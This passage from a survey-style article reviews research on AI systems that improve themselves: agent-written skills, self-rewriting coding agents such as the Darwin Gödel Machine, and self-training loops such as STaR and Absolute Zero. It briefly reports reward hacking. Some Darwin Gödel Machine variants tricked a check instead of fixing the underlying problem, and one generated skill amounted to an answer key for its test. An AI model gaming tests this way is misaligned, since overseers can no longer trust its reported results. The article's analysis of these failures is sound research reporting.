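Li and colleagues read a dozen of the runs with the most extreme results to explain them. On two of the three harnesses, most of the agents they checked never mentioned the skills, so the content could not have mattered. On the third, writing the skill sometimes used up effort that should have gone into the task. In one run, the agent produced a correct 3D export while writing its skill but left it in a temporary folder, because its instructions said not to solve the task yet. Other skills presented errors as fact. One gave the units of a file's measurements as millimetres,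 and the agents that trusted it calculated a mass that was off by a factor of 1,000. The benchmark's maintainers later changed that test to accept the millimetre reading too, so the test was partly at fault. The clearest success came from a skill that listed the exact items the test would check, which made it more like an answer key than a skill.

So the drop of 8 to 11 points comes partly from bad writing, but also from skills that agents never opened and from the way the experiment divided the work. The result still shows that asking a model to write a skill before it has done the task is a poor way to get one.

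Human-written skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. Length seems to matter, since tasks with compact or medium-length skills gained about 20 points, while those with the longest documentation gained 0.7 points. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' view that models do best with long, detailed playbooks. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because only five tasks had the longest skills, and an ACE playbook consists of short entries drawn from the agent's own work. Neither group tested the other's format, so it is still unclear how much an agent should read.

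### Attempts to close the gap

Most of the 2026 attempts let the model revise a skill after seeing how it performs. SkillRevise edits an imperfect skill using records of its use. SkillPivot has a stronger "teacher" role take over from a point in a failed attempt, then uses the difference between the two attempts to make a small edit to the skill. SkillMaster trains the agent to write, refine and choose skills itself.

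Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, go further by making the revision procedure a skill too. An optimising agent reads that procedure, studies failed runs, proposes one or two changes, tests them, and sends each to an independent reviewer. It can apply the same steps to the procedure itself. Tao and colleagues compared the results on 83 SkillsBench tasks, using the model GPT-6 Luna throughout:

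| Where the skill came from | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No skill | 45.5% |
| The agent, before attempting the task | 42.9% |
| SkillCreator, an automated version of Anthropic's skill-writing tool | 48.0% |
| SkillEvolver, which revises skills by a fixed procedure | 54.5% |
| Human authors | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ with its original procedure | 55.9% |
| Skill∞ with its self-revised procedure | 60.7% |

The last two rows bear most directly on recursive self-improvement. The original procedure had accepted two changes in a row to one skill while the same error persisted. The agent noticed this and wrote a stricter rule, under which a change that leaves the score the same is kept only if the test run shows progress on the error it was meant to fix. With the revised procedure, the agent selected 54% of the changes that left the score the same, down from 83%, and the final pass rate was 4.8 points higher.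 The system had improved the way it improves, which meets even the stricter definitions of "recursive" from Yang and from *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents*. But it tried at most four new versions of the procedure, and Tao and colleagues then used the best one unchanged for all 83 skills, so the experiment can't show whether such improvements would continue.

The lead over human-written skills calls for more caution because the optimising agent could read the tests and reference solutions for its training tasks, whereas people wrote theirs independently of the benchmark. Human-written skills also stayed well ahead in cybersecurity, natural science and finance.

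### From a failed export to a stored skill

In one of these tasks, the agent must export the parts of a 3D scene as separate files, plus a combined file for each group of parts. The starting skill contained only general advice, and the agent failed every test trial when using it.

In a training run, all 60 parts passed, but the combined file for one group, the "slewing unit", failed. Its shape differed from the correct one by 103.0 on a measure with a limit of 0.0002. The optimising agent compared the run with the reference solution and found two mistakes in the exporter. It had collected only the parts directly under each group, and had recorded their positions relative to the group instead of the whole scene.

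The agent then wrote a reusable export script and added two rules to the skill: a part belongs to the nearest named group above it, and every position must be converted to scene coordinates before export. It rewrote the skill's description to specify which files the skill produces. It also recorded that a combined file that still missed the 0.0002 limit would prove it wrong. The reviewer, who saw the files and results but not the agent's reasoning, confirmed that the script existed and matched its instructions.

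A new agent starts with no memory of any of this. It reads the description, opens the skill, and can run the script instead of working out the geometry again. With the finished skill, the agent passed all five test trials.

Unlike the coding agent in the online shop, which kept its note untested, this agent made a prediction, a test checked it, and a reviewer looked at the result before the change became permanent. The agent also had a reference solution, which is rare in real work, showing which group each part belonged to. With only a failed test, it might have guessed wrong and saved the guess, as happened with the millimetres. Any mistake or sabotage in a saved script also spreads to every agent that loads it.

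### What iteration costs

All of these methods use extra compute, but some pay for it on every question and others pay mostly in advance. Wunderlich and colleagues measured the first kind. They tested 34 configurations of four strategies on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, using Llama 3.1 70B. A single step-by-step answer was right 64.3% of the time. Self-refinement, as noted above, did worse than that. The best results for the other three strategies were:

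| Strategy | How it works | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | Sample several answers and take the most common | 68.7% |
| Debate | Several copies of the model read each other's answers and revise their own | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | Several copies answer, and further layers combine the answers | 71.4% |

The best gain, 7.1 points, took about 20 times the compute of a single answer. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on each figure is nearly 3 points, so the gain is real, but the order of the top two strategies may be due to chance.

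Returns also fell quickly as compute increased. On hard questions, which the model normally got right less than a quarter of the time, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 13.6% with up to five times the compute, but 15 to 20 times the compute raised it only to 17.4%. On easy questions, the full budget added 2.2 points. Wunderlich and colleagues suggest saving the extra compute for hard questions, which requires some way to recognise them beforehand.

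Newer models don't reliably do better with more samples. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 gained 12 points with five samples per question but only 8 with twenty. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 3.7 points in both cases.

None of these strategies changes the agent, so the next question takes just as much compute. Improving an instruction or skill takes more compute at the start, but the agent can reuse the result. If a trial run takes about as much compute as an ordinary answer, an agent that uses 20 times the normal compute per question will have used more than 700 extra answers' worth after 37 questions. That is roughly what GEPA needed in the case where it used the fewest trial runs. This estimate leaves out the compute for writing the new instructions and for reading a longer one on every later call, but for a frequent task the difference is large.

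A similar calculation applies to skills. Tao and colleagues report that optimising one skill used an average of 8.7 million input tokens, most of them cached, and 66,000 output tokens. Improving the optimisation procedure itself cost as much as optimising about eleven skills. Spread across all 83 skills, this added less than 15% to the cost of each. On a subset of tasks where the method already worked well, trying eight candidate skills instead of one raised the pass rate from 47.5% to 82.5%.

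Chen and colleagues conclude from work on inference strategies that much of the gain in this area comes from choosing methods with their cost in mind rather than from recursion. For stored changes, that choice depends mainly on how often the task recurs. Several million tokens may be worth spending on an export that a company runs every day, but they are wasted on one that nobody needs again.

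## Rewriting the agent's own code

An agent that improves its skills still runs on harness code that somebody else wrote. This code determines which tools the model can call, how it edits a file, and how many attempts it makes at a task. An agent that can rewrite this code can improve more than one that only edits notes, but a single bad edit can leave it unable to edit anything again. The best-known theoretical safeguard is to forbid any change that the system hasn't first proved worthwhile.

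### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program with two parts. One part works on the task, such as steering a robot. The other, the *proof searcher*, looks for rewrites of the whole program, together with mathematical proofs that they are worth making. It reasons from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the program's own starting code and a *utility function*, which defines success. A typical utility is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life:

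*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t*+1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r* is the reward at each step, *t* is the current step and *T* is the last. The machine rewrites itself only after proving that

*u*(switch now) > *u*(keep the current program)

If the machine keeps its current program, that program will go on searching for other rewrites. The expected value of keeping it therefore includes the value of any better rewrite it might find later. If waiting had the higher expected value, the machine could not prove that it should switch now. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine proves it should make is "globally optimal", given the axioms and the utility function.

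The condition also covers the rewriting procedure. The proof searcher is part of the program, so a rewrite can replace it, and the utility counts everything that happens afterwards, including the changes the new searcher would make. A rewrite that earned reward today but damaged the searcher would fail the condition unless the reward outweighed the lost improvements. The machine therefore doesn't need a second system to check the searcher, or a third to check the second. Some of these proofs could be easy. For example, to justify doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines, the machine only has to show that switching is better, without calculating the utility of either option.

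Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove, so the machine must ignore some real improvements. Time is a more practical obstacle. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries many short programs that generate proofs, and each program's share of the time shrinks exponentially with its length. With ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions would get about one part in 10²⁰. Schmidhuber's analysis treats this slowdown as a constant factor because it doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem, but a constant that large rules out the search in practice.

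There are also no known axioms from which to derive how a code change will affect an agent built on a language model. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a new testing tool may help one agent and confuse another, depending on how the model was trained.

### From proof to testing

Later systems replaced the proof with an experiment in which they make the change, run the new version, and check its score. This is feasible but gives a weaker guarantee, because a test shows only that a change helped on certain tasks. It doesn't show that the change will keep helping or that it leaves the system better at making its next change.

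The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, starts with a short program called an *improver*. The improver takes another program and a way to score it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one that scores highest. Since the improver is also a program, it can take its own code as input. An improver's score is the average result of the programs it improves, so STOP favours versions that are better at improving other programs. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a review of the evidence in 114 studies, reports that STOP's revised improver did better with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, so the method evidently needs a strong enough model.

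In STOP, the improver is separate from the programs it works on. The Gödel Agent is a single system that both solves tasks and rewrites itself. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but does not use that machine's proofs. According to Ren and colleagues, it rewrites itself by *monkey patching*, which means replacing parts of a program while it is running.

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a simpler approach, used in an agent called SICA. The best agent so far reviews the record of earlier versions, picks an improvement, and writes the next version. The ranking combines benchmark score, running time and cost. This rule is greedy, so a version that scores slightly lower never produces a successor, even if it opens up a more promising direction.

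### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps weaker versions for this reason. It starts with one simple coding agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a tool for running commands and another for viewing files or overwriting them whole. Each of its 80 iterations produces one new agent:

1. **Choose a parent.** DGM picks an agent from its archive, favouring high scores and agents with few children.
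2. **Diagnose.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software developer.
3. **Edit.** The parent carries out the request on its own code, which creates the child.
4. **Test.** The child attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a larger set.
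5. **Store.** The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. DGM discards the rest.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to a weight *w*:

*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

Here *α* is the share of tasks the agent solves and *n* is its number of working children. An agent that solves half its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so DGM is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent. This helped in practice, as the ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench include two versions that scored below their own parents.

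Zhang, Hu and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot has programming exercises in several languages. They also ran DGM with parts of it removed or changed:

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
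| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the finished agent scored 30.7% and the starting agent 14.2%. The starting agent did about equally well on the 50 tasks used in the search, so those tasks were probably no easier than the rest. The finished agent scored lower on the full benchmark than on the 50 tasks, as one would expect when a search picks the best of many agents on the same tasks, because some of the winner's lead is due to luck.

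In a side experiment, some variants raised their scores by tricking a check instead of fixing the underlying problem. The main runs had a possible leak, because the model that diagnosed failures was given the benchmark's private tests for the failed task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of answers written into the code.

A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, compared with $5 on Polyglot, where a cheaper model did the tasks.

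Many of the edits were sensible engineering. DGM gave its agent a way to view selected lines of a file and to replace specific text without overwriting the rest. It also had the agent make several attempts at a task and use another model to choose the best one. Part of the higher score therefore comes from using more compute on each task, as with the sampling strategies in the previous section.

To see whether the improvements depended on the original model, Zhang, Hu and colleagues put other models into the finished agents:

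| Benchmark | New model | Starting agent | Finished agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

They conclude that the improvements generalise across models. The SWE-bench results support this, but the gains of just over one point on Polyglot are weak evidence. Those gains may be small because the Polyglot agent had learned to work around weaknesses of o3-mini, the model used for those tests, that the Claude models didn't share. The experiment swapped models in complete agents, so it can't show which individual edits transferred. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent developed on Polyglot, but the Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

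### Judging a version by its descendants

DGM assumes that an agent that scores well on coding tasks will also be good at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2025) tested this assumption and found weak support for it. The scores that guide DGM and SICA had correlations of 0.27 to 0.44 with the later success of an agent's descendants, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some high-scoring agents had poor descendants, and some mediocre agents had very successful ones.

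Their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), judges an agent by its *clade*, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The clade's score is the share of its attempted tests that it has passed. Suppose agent A passes 10 tests out of 20, but its two children pass only 4 out of 20 each. Agent B passes 8 out of 20, and its two children pass 12 and 13 out of 20. A itself scores higher than B, but A's clade has passed 30% of its tests and B's has passed 55%, so HGM would favour B. The choice is partly random, so that branches with few results can still be picked. Clade scores correlated with later success at 0.63 and 0.78 on the two benchmarks.

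HGM also separates testing from producing new agents. DGM runs a batch of tests on each new agent as soon as it is created, whereas HGM assigns one test at a time and can stop testing an agent that keeps failing.

With GPT-5-mini as the model, HGM scored 56.67% on SWE-bench Verified, while DGM and SICA scored 50% and 53.33%, not necessarily in that order. On a set of 60 tasks, HGM's lead over the next-best system would be only two tasks. The saving in compute is more impressive, as HGM used 2.38 times fewer CPU-hours. When Wang and colleagues gave the resulting agent a stronger model, GPT-5, it matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite, another version of the benchmark.

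Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with access to the true long-run value of every clade could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, and that searching for proofs uses no resources. HGM only estimates these values, so it has none of the Gödel machine's guarantees.

### Making the improver editable

HGM changes the rule the search uses to pick a parent, but people still design that rule. In DGM, people also wrote the instructions for the diagnosis with coding in mind. The focus on coding works because rewriting an agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding, unlike one that gets better at writing poetry, may get better at rewriting itself.

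*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this dependence. A *hyperagent* is one editable program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a *meta agent*, which makes the improvements. The meta agent can see earlier versions and their results, and can rewrite any of the program's code, including its own.

On Polyglot, the system improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as much as DGM. The larger differences came outside coding. In one task, agents had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In another, they wrote the reward functions used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores from five runs on tasks kept out of the search:

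| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM adapted to each task by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The system did at least as well as the hand-adapted DGM, though the difference was not statistically significant. Starting scores of zero make its progress look larger than it was. The starting agent scored zero on paper decisions because it didn't answer in the required format, whereas random guesses in that format would be correct about half the time.

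Some changes to the meta agent were ones a careful engineer might make. It added code to track scores across versions and a memory to store its conclusions. According to one entry, version 55 judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, while version 64 was better balanced. The entry included a suggestion to combine their strengths.

### Whether the improvers got better

All of these systems keep parts of the improvement process fixed, and none of them changes the model's weights. DGM can't edit its tests, its archive or its rule for choosing parents, and neither could the hyperagents in the main Hyperagents experiments. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents as "fully open-ended", which overstates what the system can change. The Red Queen Gödel Machine goes further by letting the evaluator change along with the agents.

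A fixed test makes progress easier to measure and doesn't rule out recursion in Yampolskiy's strong sense. But a rising benchmark score can't show that a system is getting better at making improvements, because an improver that stays the same can also produce better and better agents by trying many changes and keeping the good ones.

The DGM experiments suggest that this ordinary search, with a fixed improver, accounts for roughly three fifths of the gain. When the starting agent made every edit, the score still rose by 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and by 14 points on Polyglot, compared with 24. The rest may come from better improvers. In the full system, 51% of children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the improver stayed fixed. But the full SWE-bench run also cost more than twice as much as the fixed-improver run. Zhang, Hu and colleagues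 ran the full system three times on Polyglot, with consistent results, but report only one figure for each reduced version.

A more direct method, which Chen, Zhu and Zheng call a *swap test*, is to give an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and budget and compare what they produce. In their audit, 26 studies claim a better improver. Of these, 23 report some related comparison, but only four give both improvers the same starting system and budget.

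Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment close to a swap test. They asked hyperagents developed on paper review and robot reward design to produce an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, a task new to them. The meta agent had 50 iterations and could not change itself during the test.

| What came from the earlier runs | Gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
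| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

The developed meta agent improved the same starting task agent far more than the original meta agent did. This is the best evidence among these systems that an improver became better at improving. The developed meta agent also carried over to a subject it had not worked on before. Agents from the hand-adapted DGM runs produced no gain in a similar test.

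The size of the gain still calls for some caution, partly because the starting task agent again scored zero due to its answer format. The test therefore partly measures whether a meta agent can find and fix that problem. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues started from a grader that already worked, 200 iterations raised its accuracy on the full benchmark only from 56.1% to 60.1%. The meta agents also ran for the same number of iterations but may have used different amounts of compute. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) recommends counting evaluation calls, tokens and elapsed compute as well.

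The advantage also shrank over a longer run. After 200 iterations in which the hyperagents could keep changing themselves, those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those starting afresh reached 0.610, but the difference was not statistically significant. The better improver saved time but didn't clearly lead to a better final agent. To show that gains compound, researchers would have to repeat the swap test over several generations and find that the advantage keeps growing. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues don't claim to have shown this.

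### Where the benchmarks stand

The SWE-bench and Polyglot scores above depend heavily on the model inside the agent, so they are a poor guide to what coding agents can do today. DGM's finished agent scored 50% on SWE-bench with a model released in 2024 and 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of these systems trains its own model, so gains from a better model have to come from outside the system.

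*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (June 2026), a newer benchmark, tested whether coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can design another agent that beats a human design. Only 5 of 39 configurations beat the average of the human-built baseline, and none fully surpassed that baseline on SWE-bench or on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

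## Changing the model's weights

The agents in the previous section kept the same model throughout. A model can also produce material for its own further training, and that training changes what it can do in any harness. The result is harder to inspect than a code edit, which an engineer can read line by line. A training run slightly shifts billions of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own, so in practice engineers find out what has changed by testing the new model.

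Most methods build on the training loop described earlier. The model writes practice answers, a signal such as an answer key selects some of them, and *fine-tuning* (further training of an existing model) makes similar answers more likely. The changed model then writes the next batch. Even a method that filters its training examples strictly can keep the resulting model without testing it. Chen, Wang and Qu call these loops the closest thing the field has to an industrial standard.

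### STaR: learning from answers that came out right

The simplest case is the Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten examples of written-out reasoning. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer for every question.
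2. STaR keeps the reasoning wherever the answer matches the key.
3. For each question the model got wrong, STaR shows it the correct answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads there. It keeps the successful attempts and deletes the hint from them.
4. STaR fine-tunes the original model on everything it kept, and the result starts the next round.

For example, the model might reason its way to the answer on 300 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions with five options each, and guess on the other 700. About 140 of the guesses would be right, so 440 pieces of reasoning would pass the filter, nearly a third of which reached the right answer by luck. With hints, the model might produce usable reasoning for 260 of the 560 questions it missed. The original model would then train on these 700 examples. If the new version answers 550 questions correctly without hints, the next round starts with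 more material, some of it from harder questions.

Without the hints, a question that the model never gets right contributes nothing to training, and the loop stops once the model can't solve anything new. Every fine-tuning run starts from the original model to avoid overfitting, so each round builds on the last only through the training data.

A model trained with STaR scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The same model scored 60.0% when trained to answer without reasoning, and a model 30 times larger scored 73.0%. On addition of numbers with up to five digits, training with STaR gave 89.5% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for training without reasoning.

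Although this style of training can raise accuracy, *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that it often worsens *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. This is a particular problem for later methods that use the model's confidence or agreement with itself as the training signal.

### The model as its own judge and opponent

STaR needs an answer key, which doesn't exist for a request such as "write a polite complaint to my landlord". In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model grade its own answers. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of how to grade. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each out of five. The researchers then paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and trained the model to make the higher-scoring one more likely.

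After training on human examples alone, the model beat GPT-4 Turbo in 9.94% of comparisons, as judged by GPT-4. Two rounds of self-grading raised this to 15.38% and then 20.44%. The model's grades also moved closer to human rankings, so the second round started with a model that was better at both grading and writing answers. This is recursion in a limited sense, because the model's grades help train the version that does the next round of grading.

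The method did not improve mathematics or logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues infer that it mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge better. They expect the effect to level off, but two rounds are too few to show where. As with self-critique, the judge may also miss the same errors as the writer.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which trains a model against its own previous version. The method starts with prompts that already have good reference answers. In each round, the previous version answers these prompts, and the new version learns to prefer the reference answers to its predecessor's. Over several rounds, SPIN raised a small model's average on a set of standard benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, while further ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers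 brought no gain or made the model worse.

SPIN's objective provably reaches its best value only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the reference answers, which leaves no difference to learn from. The method gets more out of a fixed set of answers, but it doesn't train the model to surpass them.

### Inventing the problems

In games such as chess and Go, programs have become superhuman by playing against themselves, because the rules provide unlimited positions and a clear winner. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried a similar approach with computer code in *Absolute Zero*. One model plays two roles. As *proposer*, it writes a short program and an input. The Python interpreter runs the program, rejects it if it fails, and records the output. As *solver*, the model sees two of the three parts (program, input and output) and must infer the third. Python then checks the answer.

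In shortened form, training maximises this objective:

*J*(*θ*) = E[*r*ₚ(*τ*, *θ*) + *λ* *r*ₛ(*y*, *a*)]

- *θ* stands for the model's weights, and *J*(*θ*) is the score that training tries to raise.
- *τ* is a task from the proposer.
- *a* is the correct answer according to Python, and *y* is the solver's answer.
- *r*ₚ is the proposer's reward for the task, and *r*ₛ is the solver's reward for the answer.
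- *λ* is a number, zero or more, that sets how much answers count relative to tasks.
- E is the average over the tasks and answers that the model produces.

The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The solver attempts each task several times, and the proposer's reward is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of attempts that succeed. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the proposer's reward is 0. With eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.25 if the solver succeeds six times and 0.875 if it succeeds once. The formula therefore gives the highest reward for tasks that the solver almost never gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as rewarding moderate difficulty.

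*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver gets right in half its attempts. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the reward for R-Zero's proposer as 1 − 2|*s* − ½|, where *s* is the solver's success rate, minus a penalty for repeating earlier questions. Before the penalty, a task solved in six of eight attempts would earn 0.5, one solved in four would earn 1, and one solved only once would earn 0.25. R-Zero also doesn't use the interpreter. It treats the solver's most common answer as correct, so it can cover questions that no program can check. But if the solver makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, training reinforces that mistake.

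Absolute Zero trained models only on their own coding tasks, but they also improved in mathematics. One model with seven billion weights gained 10.9 points, and another of the same size, which had started as a coding specialist, gained 15.2. The finished systems scored 1.8 points higher on average across coding and mathematics than earlier ones trained on tens of thousands of human-written examples. Larger models gained more. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively.

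"Zero data" describes only this stage of training. The models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text and code, so the jump in mathematics may partly reflect ability they already had but rarely showed. Chen, Wang and Qu report that researchers are still working out when such training creates new ability and when it only exposes existing ability.

Systems from 2026 extend the approach beyond code and mathematics. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents to answer questions by searching, without a prepared set of questions and answers, and reports that they match or exceed strong systems trained on such a set. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies the approach to models that work with images. It adds a third role, which writes code to draw the pictures the questions are about, and improves results on a wide range of visual reasoning tests. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the proposer and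 solver to cover tasks with no checkable answer. It still needs outside guidance, in the form of a predefined set of preferences.

### The model as teacher and author of its lessons

*Distillation* normally means training a small model to imitate a larger one. In *on-policy self-distillation*, the student and teacher are the same model with the same weights, but the teacher's input also includes extra information, such as a reference solution. The student attempts a problem, and the teacher assesses the attempt one token at a time. If the student is about to make a wrong step in a calculation, the teacher uses the extra information to give that step a lower probability. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

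This gives the model much more detailed guidance than a single right-or-wrong verdict at the end. Chen, Wang and Qu count 56 papers on the method, nearly all recent, and call it the most closed training loop in routine use. But the loop is less closed than that if a person or a checking program supplies the reference solution.

The student can also learn to sound certain without learning how to find the answer, because a teacher that has seen the solution tends to write shorter, more direct text. Some papers in the survey report that training becomes unstable or that answers get shorter. Others find that in models that reason at length, the basic method weakens checking and reconsidering, which it is supposed to strengthen.

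SEAL gives the model more control. Zhou and colleagues describe how the model writes its own training material or instructions for the update, which a fine-tuning run then applies. For example, it might turn an article into a list of separate facts and train on the list. The updated model then takes a test, and its score becomes the reward for writing that material. The model learns from the material in one loop and learns what kind of material to write in another. The second loop makes SEAL closer to recursive self-improvement than STaR, whose procedure never changes. Other systems automate a model's entire post-training, which brings them closer to building a successor.

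### Training while the model is in use

All of these methods normally run before anyone uses the new model, but *test-time training* updates the weights during use. Chen, Wang and Qu describe three forms. In the first, the system turns the current question into a small training exercise, fine-tunes on it, and then answers. This can correct a misconception that the system wouldn't fix by rereading its draft. In the second, the system turns its reasoning on past questions, which it would normally discard, into small lasting memories. In the third, periodic "sleep" phases move recent information from the model's context into its weights.

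The survey's supplementary search found 87 papers on test-time training, and the number is growing quickly. But its examples are research systems, so they don't show how many commercial products in late 2026 change their weights during use. There are practical reasons to expect few products to do so for individual customers. A provider can serve many customers from one set of weights. With personal updates, it would have to store and load a separate version, or at least a separate add-on, for each customer, while a text file of notes provides some of the same benefit much more cheaply. A single shared update would avoid the need for separate versions, but a mistake learned from one person's session could then affect everyone. Either way, the provider would need to check after each update that the model had kept its safety training.

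### How the loops break down

The best-known warning about self-training comes from a 2024 *Nature* paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. They found that when each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output, rare material disappears first and then the output degenerates, a process called *model collapse*. Suppose one text in 1,000 uses an unusual expression. A random sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of missing it, and a model that learns only from that sample cannot recover it. Over many generations, models lose more and more rare items this way.

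This result applies most directly to loops that train on whatever the model produces. STaR and Absolute Zero discard answers that fail a check, and the check adds information that the model's own output lacks. But a reliable check does not guarantee stable training. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, on a fixed set of competitive programming problems, with rewards based on running the code. The share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% in 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200.

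That was a single run, but shorter runs showed the same pattern. Lin trained two sizes of the model in ten consecutive stages of 20 steps, with several random starting points, and performance repeatedly peaked and dropped within a stage. Lin's explanation is that training first sharpens useful habits and then narrows the model around whatever happened to earn reward, overwriting its broader programming ability. Standard penalties for moving the weights too far did not prevent this. Other remedies had mixed results:

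| Training method | Final score, 3B model | Final score, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method | 4.9% | 11.8% |
| The same, with a memory that decides after each stage what to keep | 9.5% | 13.8% |
| The same, continuing each time from the best point of the last stage | 8.2% | 22.2% |
| GRPO, which scores each answer against others to the same problem | not reported | 20.7% |
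| GRPO, continuing from the best point | not reported | 17.0% |

With GRPO, models kept more of the gain from one stage to the next, but they still lost about 17 points between the peak and the end of a stage, as they did with REINFORCE. The last row averages only three runs, one of which collapsed in its final stage. The experiments used small models and only one kind of task, so they are weak evidence of how often larger training runs fail. But they show that a model can get worse at the task it is training on, even with an accurate evaluator. Going back to the best version helps, but only if someone has saved it and measures performance often enough to notice the peak.

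Self-play adds another risk because the model also chooses what to practise. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separates two safeguards that earlier work had mixed together. The solver had to predict what programs would print, and it started with an accuracy of about 14%. The first safeguard is a filter that admits a program as a task only if it runs and gives the same output twice. The second is a *grounded* reward, which depends on the program's true output rather than on agreement among the solver's 16 attempts.

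With the filter on, accuracy reached 71% under grounded rewards and 67% when the solver was rewarded only for agreeing with itself. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under every combination of rewards, for two separate reasons. A solver rewarded for agreement can earn full reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. A solver with a grounded reward doesn't have this problem, but the proposer fills the training set with programs whose output varies from run to run, so the solver learns nothing even from the true output.

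A second experiment supports this explanation. Pu and colleagues replaced Python with a tiny language in which every valid program has exactly one output. Without a filter, solvers with grounded rewards now stayed near their starting level, while those that relied on agreement still got worse. A grounded reward can therefore prevent collapse when the tasks are sound. In Python, the filter had to ensure that the tasks were sound, and it used information from outside the model, since the interpreter decided which programs to admit.

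Small failures in the filter were hard to notice. When it let through 5% of the programs it should have rejected, the solver's agreement with itself began to diverge from its true accuracy during training, but its test score fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. The score was still 65.1% when the filter let through 20%, but it was 0.4% at 40%. Even then, a broader average over several kinds of test stayed above its starting level, so anyone watching only that average would have missed the failure.

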